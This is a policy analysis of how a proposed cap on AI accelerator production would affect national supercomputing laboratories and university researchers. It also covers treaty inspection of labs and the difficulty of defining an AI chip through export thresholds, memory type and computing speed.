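Most simulations wait for data from memory, so supporters of AI chips argue that they can tolerate slower arithmetic, which is true only while the arithmetic keeps up with the memory. A simple heat-flow calculation does about half an operation for each byte it reads. For this calculation, the B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 trillion operations a second, but the chip's native 64-bit circuits manage 1.3 trillion. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code on AMD's current chips and found that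 memory was the limit for most of them. They calculate that arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of these on Rubin and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, an AI chip with only 5 trillion native 64-bit operations a second.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since AMD is preparing a chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic and RIKEN plans to use Nvidia's GPUs. The AMD tests are the better guide to existing programs, because Matsuoka's case rests mostly on a theoretical model that he intends to test in a later paper. He also concedes that emulation would slow the three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in materials and molecular simulations. On a B300, it would run five to seven times slower than memory speed allows, though still faster than on the chip's native 64-bit circuits.

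### Would chipmakers turn back to science?

Some evidence suggests AI demand is crowding out scientific computing. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 Top500 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, compared with 45 a year earlier. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the drop to purchases by large cloud companies, which have made memory and other components hard to get. Lux was due in early 2026 but opened to scientific users only in November.

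The low number has other possible explanations. Laboratories buy their largest machines several years apart, and TOP500 expects the next change at the top when a new generation of systems is ready. Owners of AI clusters often don't run the test, so the list misses much of the computing firms are building. Lux's delay could have had many causes. Still, a laboratory that wants memory and accelerators in 2026 is competing with much larger buyers, and an accelerator cap would make that competition easier.

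People who expect a cap to hurt science point out that laboratories could not fund the development of modern accelerators on their own. Replacing every machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers would take 500,000 H100s, which would cost $12.5 billion at about $25,000 each. Nvidia's data-centre business earned that much every 11 days in the quarter to October 2026. If the purchases were spread over five years, they would bring in $2.5 billion a year, enough to interest a supplier but not to pay for a family of chips, its software and a new generation every year or two.

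AMD designed the MI430X for science, but it belongs to the same MI400 series as the MI455X, so sales to AI firms help pay for the technology the two chips share. Intel's GPU Max, which Aurora uses, never found many AI customers, and Intel began winding down the line in 2024 to concentrate on AI chips.

AI companies also help pay for some of the new laboratory machines directly. The Department of Energy says in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that this model of shared investment and shared computing power brings machines into service faster. About half of Lux's annual hours go to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Under a cap, a company might withdraw if its AI business shrank. It might instead become more eager to join, because a share of a public machine exempt from the cap would be one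 of the few ways to get more accelerators. Any reserve for public buyers would have to account for companies joining for that reason.

A cap measured in 8-bit or 16-bit speed would help laboratories in one way, because a chip with more 64-bit circuits and fewer 8-bit and 16-bit circuits would use less of the allowance. An MI355X already provides about eight times as much native 64-bit speed per H100-equivalent as a Rubin. But manufacturers would probably earn more by using their limited allowance to make chips for AI firms, so they wouldn't have much reason to make more scientific chips without a separate allowance for them.

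As with phones and PCs, an accelerator cap would probably ease supply for a few years and slow progress in the 2030s. An input cap without a reserve would hurt laboratories sooner, because governments set their budgets years in advance and they cannot easily outbid AI firms.

### CPUs, older machines and scientific chips

Laboratories could avoid accelerators altogether. LineShine is the first machine on the list to exceed two exaflops with CPUs alone, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026). It also leads a second test, HPCG, which depends more on memory and resembles many simulations more closely than Linpack does. LineShine scored 22 petaflops on HPCG and El Capitan 17.4. (A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop.)

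The extra cost in electricity is small for a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. LineShine performs 52 billion operations per second for each watt, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would draw about 6 megawatts less, saving about $4 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour.

But LineShine's CPUs are unusually powerful. Each can do about 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second at peak, nearly as many as El Capitan's MI300A. On a benchmark that allows shorter numbers, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops, the same as JUPITER. A cap that exempted CPUs would exempt a machine with considerable AI capability, while an input cap would affect these CPUs just as it would other advanced chips. Few laboratories outside China could buy anything similar now.

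Moving back to CPUs would also waste a lot of programming work. The US government spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, in which scientists rewrote many programs for machines like Frontier. Laboratories that stayed with CPUs would avoid this problem, and 209 machines on the list have no accelerators.

Keeping machines longer would be a cheaper way to reduce the need for new chips. If laboratories replaced their machines every seven years instead of every five, they would need about 71,000 H100s a year instead of 100,000. Fugaku, which started work in 2020, still ranks ninth on the main list and third on HPCG. The drawback is that older machines use more power for the same work. Fugaku uses 29.9 megawatts, and a machine as efficient as JUPITER could match its Linpack speed with 7. At the same electricity price, that difference costs about $16 million a year.

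Old machines also need spare parts, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make them harder to get. It treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it forbids salvaging or reselling their components without authorisation. A laboratory that wanted to run Frontier for ten years would need an exception.

Dedicated scientific chips are the third option. The MI430X is due in 2027, when Świrydowicz and colleagues plan to test their predictions on it, so its real advantage over ordinary AI chips is still unknown. It would use HBM and leading-edge wafers, so it would need its own exemption from a broad cap. China's SW26010-Pro is only about four times as fast at 16-bit operations as at 64-bit ones. That balance suits simulation, but the chip performs 14 trillion 64-bit operations a second, less than half as many as an H100.

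### Inspecting classified laboratories

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor any networked cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the text lists "every supercomputer" as an example. CPU-only machines would also be covered, because the definition of AI chips can include hardware that people could repurpose for AI. Within 120 days, governments would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and register the chips' type, quantity and serial numbers. Inspectors would then continuously check how owners used the clusters.

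Inspectors would have good reason to watch the laboratories closely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and El Capitan could do that many in about 17 hours at the 16.7 exaflops it reached on the benchmark that uses shorter numbers. Actual training would be less efficient, but a weekend without monitoring might be enough. The largest recent models need far more computing, so El Capitan would take much longer to train one.

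Some of the proposed checks fit scientific machines badly, such as the rule to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. Oak Ridge operates Lux alongside Frontier, and El Capitan's MI300A has CPU cores and accelerators that can't be separated because they share one package and the same memory. Scher and colleagues accept that the rule isn't strictly necessary and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

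Another proposal is to limit numerical precision to distinguish AI from other work. Inspectors might, for example, disable a chip's 8-bit and 16-bit circuits and leave the 64-bit ones running. El Capitan would keep its Linpack speed, but programs that use shorter numbers where they safely can would slow down. The rule would be much worse for Mission at Los Alamos, because its Rubin chips use the short-number circuits to emulate 64-bit matrix operations. Without those circuits, each chip would fall from about 200 trillion of these operations a second to 33 trillion.

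Another proposal would slow the connections between chips so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. Large simulations, such as those of climate or weapons, also exchange data constantly across thousands of chips, so the same limit could severely slow them.

Weapons laboratories would object most to checks that reveal what they compute. One way to verify a declared workload is to rerun it under supervision, but a laboratory could not hand over a warhead simulation because its program and input data are secret. A remote switch that let the treaty's council disable chips would be no easier to accept, since China would sit on the council.

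The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security for those who do enter. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Its inspectors monitored the perimeter of former missile plants and could weigh vehicles that left, but could not go inside. At Livermore, the equivalent might be meters on the power supply and network connections, which would show how heavily El Capitan was being used and whether large amounts of data came in or out.

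It is less clear whether such meters could tell a simulation from a training run. Scher and colleagues doubt that perimeter monitoring alone would give enough assurance, and their draft would require the owner to switch the machine off if inspectors could not get that assurance by any method. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. While a shutdown would mean lost revenue for a commercial data centre, it would take away Livermore's main tool for assessing nuclear weapons without test explosions, so the United States would probably refuse.

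China would have similar concerns, and its unlisted laboratory clusters would add to American suspicions. Since either country could block lenient terms for the other's laboratories, they would probably have to agree on the same terms for both. Lighter checks at a few weapons sites would leave a gap in the treaty, but the gap would be small if governments declared the number of chips there and kept it fixed. Civilian centres such as Jülich have fewer secrets and could accept inspectors much more easily.

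## What would happen to university research?

An accelerator cap would probably leave universities with fewer new AI chips but cheaper memory and ordinary servers. Biologists, chemists, physicists and climate scientists who need servers more than accelerators would benefit. AI researchers could lose if companies kept outbidding universities. Some proposals would also restrict their research directly. Governments could protect both groups by buying chips for shared public machines, which would need only a small share of the supply even if it were halved.

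### How academics get computing

Most academics rely on machines that their university owns. Some groups have a few gaming cards in a desktop computer, while leading American universities run campus-wide clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand servers. Even those clusters are far behind the ones in national laboratories and industry, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025).

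A university cluster isn't always open to everyone on campus. Germany has 87 academic clusters, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Researchers need to apply with a specific project to use 49 of them and submit a peer-reviewed proposal to use another 12, while only nine accept a simple request.

Researchers can also apply for time on shared national computers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a programme called ACCESS, which approves small requests quickly and decides large ones by competition.

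Few academics rent from cloud companies, mainly because renting costs more than buying. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) compared prices for a server with eight A100s, the Nvidia accelerator that preceded the H100. Buying one cost less than $200,000, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, but renting would still be cheaper only for a group that needed the server less than about 30 percent of the time.

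Technology companies also donate computing time to universities or sell it to them at a discount. This support helps researchers who have no hardware budget, but a company can withdraw it when its own chips run short.

### How many accelerators do research groups have?

The best-known survey of academic AI researchers' computing resources is from April 2024 and is now outdated. Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what they could use for one experiment, and the typical answer was four GPUs for several days. About 85 percent had no cloud budget, and one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days for GPUs. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media.

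*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 lead authors and found that most projects used between one and eight GPUs. The papers it studied, published from 2022 to 2024, used a median of four. Published figures may be too low, because 46 percent of the authors whose answers could be checked against their papers had used more GPUs than the papers reported.

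The most recent figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao et al., 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Only 11.7 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more GPUs. The median paper's hardware could do about 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as four A100s or about 1.3 H100-equivalents. The sample includes papers by company researchers, who tend to have more hardware, so the academic median is probably lower. Most groups would therefore be far below the 16 H100-equivalents at which clusters would start to be monitored under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

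Fewer surveys cover scientists outside AI. Australian universities had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active research computing users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). At the University of Pennsylvania, medical faculty mostly use shared clusters for large analyses but complain of queues and limited GPU access, according to the Perelman School of Medicine's *Understanding the Future of Research Computing at PSOM*.

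A computing cluster can have long queues while much of its capacity goes unused. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that one GPU cluster used only 29 percent of its GPU computing capacity over ten days, even though the median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. Ten days on one cluster can't show what is normal elsewhere, but better scheduling and software might make up for some of the new chips lost to a cap.

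### Public machines

The main American programme for AI researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 and has had more than 25 private partners. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that it has supported about 900 research teams and educators. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre in September 2026, but that Congress has not yet passed a law to make the programme itself permanent. Funding for ACCESS is due to end in 2027.

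NSF also plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional computing hubs. It will pay for coordination, training and teaching, while states, universities, companies and charities contribute to the hardware. The hubs would therefore have to buy chips in the same market as everyone else.

Britain is buying its own supercomputers through its AI Research Resource, which started with £250 million and two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn has about 1,000 Intel accelerators, which together equal roughly 6,300 H100s. The government has promised to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. That would take about 125,000 H100-equivalents, or 25,000 a year over five years. If a cap halved output, 9 million H100-equivalents a year would remain,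 and the programme would need 0.3 percent of them.

In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to increase computing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring, using AMD's MI355X chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Researchers and start-ups use the machines for free.

The European Union offers researchers time on JUPITER and other shared machines through its EuroHPC programme. It has also chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", where academics share public AI machines with start-ups and other companies. Switzerland has around 10,000 H100-class chips for its universities, more than Britain's two original machines combined.

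### What higher prices did to research budgets

Universities started paying much more for hardware at the end of 2025. In February, UBC ARC (2026), the research computing office at the University of British Columbia, reported that prices had risen more than 50 percent since early December. Delivery times had grown from two or three weeks to as long as five months. After a 50 percent price rise, a $200,000 grant would buy only two-thirds as much hardware. The office also warned that researchers might miss grant deadlines.

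University buyers also found it hard to rely on agreed prices. Manufacturers cancelled resellers' orders and made them reorder at higher prices, according to the University of Illinois' *IT Server and RAM Shortage*. Some quotes were valid for only three days, which a university that needs weeks to approve a purchase would struggle to accept. Suppliers could also raise the price of a delayed order before shipping it, according to UC Riverside's *Computer Purchasing Reminder* (2026).

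Graphics cards for AI work also became more expensive. Nvidia's online shop listed the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card at $16,000 in August 2026, compared with about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A research group with $100,000 could have bought 11 cards at the launch price but only six at the new one.

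Cloud prices may rise more slowly, because rental companies still own chips they bought earlier. The Indian firm CloudPe expects GPU rental prices in India to rise by 15 to 20 percent over 12 to 18 months. But a plant pathologist in eastern India has already cut the number of crops she studies because her cloud bills were too high, according to AI Productivity's *AI's Hunger for Memory Chips Is Forcing Scientists to Scale Back Research*, a summary of a report in *Nature*.

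These increases came when research money was already harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 percent fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. They also cite a survey of American computing departments. In its latest year, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

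### AI researchers and other scientists

Some AI researchers do work that supporters of a cap want to slow. Under Article VIII of the draft treaty, governments would control or ban research that improves methods for creating frontier models, as well as research on training methods designed for scattered machines or consumer hardware. UKRI, Britain's research funding body, is spending £60 million on two academic laboratories, one of which will study how AI can learn without huge centralised computing power. The treaty could restrict that laboratory's work however many chips it had.

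Most academic AI projects are too small to train a frontier model. Four A100s running at full speed for a year would do about 4 × 10²² operations, so they would take 25 years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. In the 2024 survey, most researchers used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. A cap on new chips would make this work more expensive without doing much to slow frontier AI.

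A cap would also affect the ordinary hardware that biologists, chemists, physicists and climate scientists use. Many of their programs need plenty of memory or 64-bit arithmetic, and some run entirely on CPUs. A cap on accelerators could make all of this equipment cheaper, while a cap on inputs, either DRAM or leading-edge wafers, would make it scarcer.

Governments could easily overlook these scientists if they reserved chips only for AI research. Britain has promised more than £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource, but is spending £76 million on four new national machines for all fields, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. Two of the four use CPUs, which suit many traditional simulations better than the AI machines do, though scientists also use the AI machines, for example to develop cancer vaccines at Cambridge.

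### Would companies outbid universities?

Under a cap that halved accelerator output, universities with fixed budgets would get fewer new chips. They would lose proportionally more than companies if companies responded by spending more, because when every buyer pays the same price, universities' share of the chips equals their share of total spending.

The table shows what would happen to a university that could buy 100 accelerators a year before the cap, at three price elasticities of demand.

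| Price elasticity | New price | Chips the university can buy | Universities' share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the old price | 25 | Falls by half |
| 1 | 2 times the old price | 50 | Stays the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times the old price | 71 | Rises by 41 percent |

In the first row, companies double their total spending to get half as many chips. The memory shortage suggests this is the most likely result at first, because data-centre owners kept buying after prices had more than quadrupled. Universities with less purchasing power had to accept long delays and quotes that were valid only briefly.

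Universities would also compete with companies for chips outside the cap. In 2024 the GPUs academics used most were gaming cards (RTX 3090), workstation cards (A6000) and A100s. If AI firms bought uncapped cards to replace accelerators, they would raise the price of hardware that many academic groups depend on. This would hurt those groups even if nobody limited what they could buy.

### Could a cap narrow the gap between universities and companies?

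The gap between companies and universities is widening quickly without a cap. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable AI models has doubled about every five months, a 4,000-fold increase over five years at that rate. The median computing capacity in Chen and colleagues' papers grew about 14-fold over the five years to 2025. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from universities.

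A cap would slow the growth of AI companies' computing power, but they would still have far more than universities. William Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, at least 25,000 times as many as a typical academic project uses. Half as many chips would still be at least 12,500 times as many. Universities would gain more from a limit on how many chips each large company could buy, because manufacturers would have to sell the rest to someone else. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to set aside a minimum share of computing for outside customers could also help, if academics got some of that share and could afford it.

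Even if a cap greatly narrowed the gap in computing power between universities and companies, it might not change which research has the most influence. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity had at least 84 percent of the total capacity each year, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Chen and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in GPU capacity is associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Their study covers only published papers that report their hardware, so it leaves out much of the companies' frontier research. But it suggests that a university group can do influential work with a handful of GPUs.

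### Second-hand accelerators

Universities could buy older accelerators from companies that replace theirs. In IT Brew's *How hardware got scarce in 2026* (2026), Michael Rosholt of the advisory firm martinwolf says that the largest data-centre companies replace high-end computers at least once a year, and that smaller businesses would still consider last year's machines leading-edge. Used accelerators would probably become available more slowly than this suggests, because companies can use them for five years or more.

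A cap would make companies keep accelerators longer, because they could not easily replace them. Fewer would reach the second-hand market, and those that did would cost more. The opposite could happen if a treaty also banned large training runs, since companies might then sell chips they no longer needed. Universities would benefit only if the treaty allowed such sales and they had enough power and cooling for the machines.

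Researchers can do useful work on older hardware if they have time. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that two RTX 3090 cards costing about $4,000 could train a model with a billion parameters in 108 days, while four H100s costing $130,000 would take eight days. Better software also helps. The model's developers used 64 GPUs for three days, but Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could do the same work in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU time.

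### Public allocation by merit

Governments could spare academics from bidding for chips by buying them for public machines and allocating time according to the quality of each proposal. This would take a small share of chip output. If the world had a million academic users and 355 GPUs for every 1,000 of them, as in Australia, universities would need 355,000 GPUs. Replacing them every five years would take 71,000 a year, or about 0.8 percent of the halved output, even if every one were an H100. The figure of a million users is an assumption, but three million would still need less than 3 percent.

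Allocation by merit tends to favour universities that already have strong research departments. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of NSF's shared machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. They may have written better proposals, but they also had more staff to help write them. ACCESS reduces this advantage by offering small, quickly approved allocations, and a public reserve under a cap could do the same.

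Public programmes that depend on donated computing would be less secure. A company with a limited supply of chips would have good reason to cut its gifts to NAIRR before it cut its own research. A government that wanted to protect academics' access to computing would need to own the machines or sign contracts that guaranteed them time on someone else's.

Funders could also award computing time along with research grants. Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, proposes that every project funded by India's national research foundation come with a set number of GPU hours, according to Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*. He says academics have received only a very small share of India's subsidised AI computing. If chip prices doubled, a grant of 10,000 GPU hours would still cover the same amount of work, whereas a cash grant would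 buy half as much.

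## How could a rule tell a civilian chip from an AI chip?

An exemption for phones, graphics cards or laboratories works only if regulators can tell which chips it covers, and no single measurement identifies them well. A limit based on computing speed would cover top gaming cards and scientific processors along with AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently a better marker, but some chips without it can run or even train large models. Governments would have to revise any test often, because consumer chips are gaining AI circuits too.

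### The American thresholds

US export rules contain the most developed numerical definition of an AI chip, under a heading called 3A090. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it can perform about twice as many steps, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is almost the same.

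The second measure, performance density, is performance per unit of chip area, counting only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that chipmakers adopted at about 16 nm. The H100's performance density is 19.4.

The Commerce Department set two tiers of thresholds in October 2023. A chip falls under the heading if it meets both conditions in any row.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
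| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Density matters because a buyer can replace one big chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into nine equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,758, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so the rule would still apply. With ten pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and the rule would no longer apply.

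The rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more do not qualify for this exemption, whatever their intended use.

In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on exports to China without moving these thresholds. It used to presume that it would refuse such exports, but it now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

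Covering too many chips is a tolerable flaw in these rules because they only restrict sales to certain countries. An American gamer can still buy a card that falls under 3A090. A production cap that used the same definition would limit the supply of that card for everyone.

### Ten chips compared

The table applies the two formulas to ten chips. AMD's MI300A powers the El Capitan supercomputer and Fujitsu's A64FX powers Fugaku. The RTX 5080 is Nvidia's second-best gaming card. Apple released the M4 Max, a laptop processor, and the A18 Pro, an iPhone processor, in 2024.

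Most figures come from the makers' specifications. The areas of the PlayStation, iPhone and Fujitsu chips and the speed of Apple's graphics circuits are third-party estimates. Rubin's density assumes two dies, each the size of the H100's.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 19 | 80 HBM | 3,350 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | about 86 | 288 HBM | up to 22,000 |
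| AMD MI300A | about 15,700 | – | 128 HBM | 5,300 |
| Fujitsu A64FX | about 220 | 0.5 | 32 HBM | 1,024 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | about 8,000 | 11 | 96 | 1,792 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 9 | 32 | 1,792 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | 9.5 | 16 | 960 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 8.6 | 16 | 576 |
| Apple M4 Max | about 900 | – | up to 128 | 546 |
| Apple A18 Pro | about 350 | 3.3 | 8 | 60 |

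### Computing speed

TPP separates the extremes easily. A Rubin has about 400 times the TPP of an iPhone processor and 58 times that of a PlayStation. Chips in the middle are harder to classify, because the RTX 5090 has 42 percent of an H100's TPP and the RTX PRO 6000 has half.

TPP also doesn't separate scientific chips from AI chips. El Capitan's MI300A has almost the same TPP as an H100. The formula multiplies operations per second by bit length, so even a chip without AI circuits can score highly. AMD's MI355X does 79 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 79 × 64, or 5,056, from those operations alone. It would still exceed 4,800 if AMD removed every circuit for shorter numbers.

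Density makes the consumer problem worse. The PlayStation 5 Pro has circuits that use AI to sharpen images, and they do 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives the console a TPP of 2,400 and a density well above 5.92, so it meets the thresholds for the top tier of the American rule and escapes only through the exemption for products outside data centres. A rule that used density without a minimum TPP would also catch phones, since the A18 Pro's density of 3.3 is above the lowest in the American table.

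A rule can also fail to catch an AI chip. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US controls focused on training and neglected the growing importance of inference, which means running a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. It has about 15 percent of an H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, which suits it to inference.

### Memory and links between chips

Memory bandwidth matters for inference because the chip has to read all of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to produce each word or word fragment. With one user, the top speed is roughly the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a 35-gigabyte model, an H100 can write at most about 95 fragments a second, an RTX PRO 6000 about 51 and an M4 Max laptop about 16, which is slow but usable for one person. The model doesn't fit in the RTX 5090's memory.

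In April 2025 US officials began requiring licences for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, according to press reports of what Intel told its Chinese customers. That limit would catch the H20 but also the RTX 5090. A limit on TPP alone would treat the H200 the same as the H100, even though the H200 has 43 percent more bandwidth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100.

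A test based on memory capacity would fail differently. The M4 Max can have more memory than an H100 because its graphics circuits share the laptop's ordinary memory. A threshold of 80 gigabytes would cover the laptop but exempt the RTX 5090.

HBM is a much better marker. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites an estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. A rule that treated every chip with HBM as an AI chip would misclassify less than a tenth of HBM supply, while one that covered all advanced chips would be wrong most of the time.

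HBM is also easy for inspectors to recognise. Since December 2024 the American rules have covered separately sold HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. An HBM stack in the H100 reaches about 6, while a gaming card's memory chip reaches about 0.7.

A rule based on HBM would still misclassify some chips. It would treat the A64FX as an AI chip because it has HBM, although its TPP is lower than that of an iPhone processor. *Hardwired*, an article on AI hardware, describes a Cerebras accelerator the size of a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of fast memory built into the chip and no HBM. The rule would miss this accelerator, although it can train models.

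Fast links between chips are a good sign of training hardware, because each step of a large training run has to wait until every GPU has shared its results, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. The first American rule, from October 2022, applied only to chips with links that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department dropped that condition a year later, after Nvidia had sold versions with slower links. An H100's links carry 900 gigabytes per second, while gaming cards have no such links. But national supercomputers also need fast links for simulation, so this test would catch chips used in them, such as the MI300A. It would also miss accelerators that only run models small enough for one chip.

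### Numerical precision

A regulator could instead compare how fast a chip calculates with short numbers and with long ones. The ratio of the two speeds clearly separates an accelerator such as Rubin from a scientific chip such as China's SW26010-Pro.

This test does not separate gaming cards from AI chips. Nvidia gives gaming cards very little 64-bit capacity, and an RTX 5090 does about 510 8-bit operations for each 64-bit one, almost the same ratio as a Rubin. Phone processors often have no fast 64-bit circuits at all. The ratio can help identify a scientific chip that deserves an exemption, but it is little help in deciding whether any other chip is an AI accelerator.

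A rule that counted only 8-bit and 16-bit operations would not penalise chips for their 64-bit circuits. This would solve the problem with a stripped-down MI355X, but the real chip would still be far above any threshold because AMD also builds it for AI.

### How the maker sells the chip

The American rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres. This exemption is the only part of the rule that frees the PlayStation 5 Pro and the RTX 5080, and it fits the way people use those products.

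Marketing, however, is the easiest thing for a company to change. Nvidia already sells the RTX 5090's chip for servers, in a version of the RTX PRO 6000. A seller can call a product a gaming card and leave cloud companies to work out how to use it in data centers. The American rule limits this by ending the exemption at a TPP of 4,800, so a misleading label can exempt only chips up to about a third as fast as an H100. That ceiling also affects honest buyers, because it catches the RTX 5090 and Nvidia's Thor car processor.

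The next table shows which chips each test would catch. "Matrix circuits" are units built for the matrix multiplication that AI needs.

| Chip | US limits before exemption | US limits after exemption | 1,400 GB/s of bandwidth | HBM | 600 GB/s links | Sold for data centres | HBM and matrix circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rubin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
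| MI300A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A64FX | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| RTX PRO 6000 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| RTX 5090 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| RTX 5080 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| M4 Max | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| A18 Pro | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

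Every test here would restrict the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, so governments would have to exempt scientific machines by owner or by use. The test in the last column comes closest to what a cap's supporters want, since it spares every consumer product and restricts the main accelerators. But it also spares the RTX PRO 6000, which AI firms would then have good reason to buy in bulk.

### The draft treaty's definition

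Scher and colleagues' draft treaty suggests that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their combination of HBM and matrix circuits, but only in its notes on monitoring production. Its legal definition is much looser. It covers "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs, TPUs and NPUs, and may also cover hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. An NPU is a small AI processor, and practically every new phone has one inside its main chip. A phone processor isn't designed primarily for AI, so it probably falls outside the definition, but the wording is open to dispute, and the draft says an annex would have to be more precise.

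According to the notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The draft therefore bases its rule on cluster size, requiring monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents of either speed or memory. That is a TPP of 253,184 (16 × 15,824) or 1,280 gigabytes of memory (16 × 80).

It would take 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the speed limit. For the RTX PRO 6000, it would take 32 cards to reach the speed limit but only 14 to reach the memory limit, so the memory limit closes part of the gap left by a test based on HBM. The memory limit could also produce odd results. Eleven M4 Max laptops with 128 gigabytes each would exceed it if their shared memory counted as accelerator memory, although together they have less than two-thirds of the speed of one H100.

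Counting clusters suits a rule about how people use chips, because owning a few cards doesn't matter until someone connects a lot of them. It doesn't work for a production cap, because a factory has to know before it starts a wafer whether the chips will count towards the cap. The same graphics chip might go to a gamer or become one of 10,000 in a data centre.

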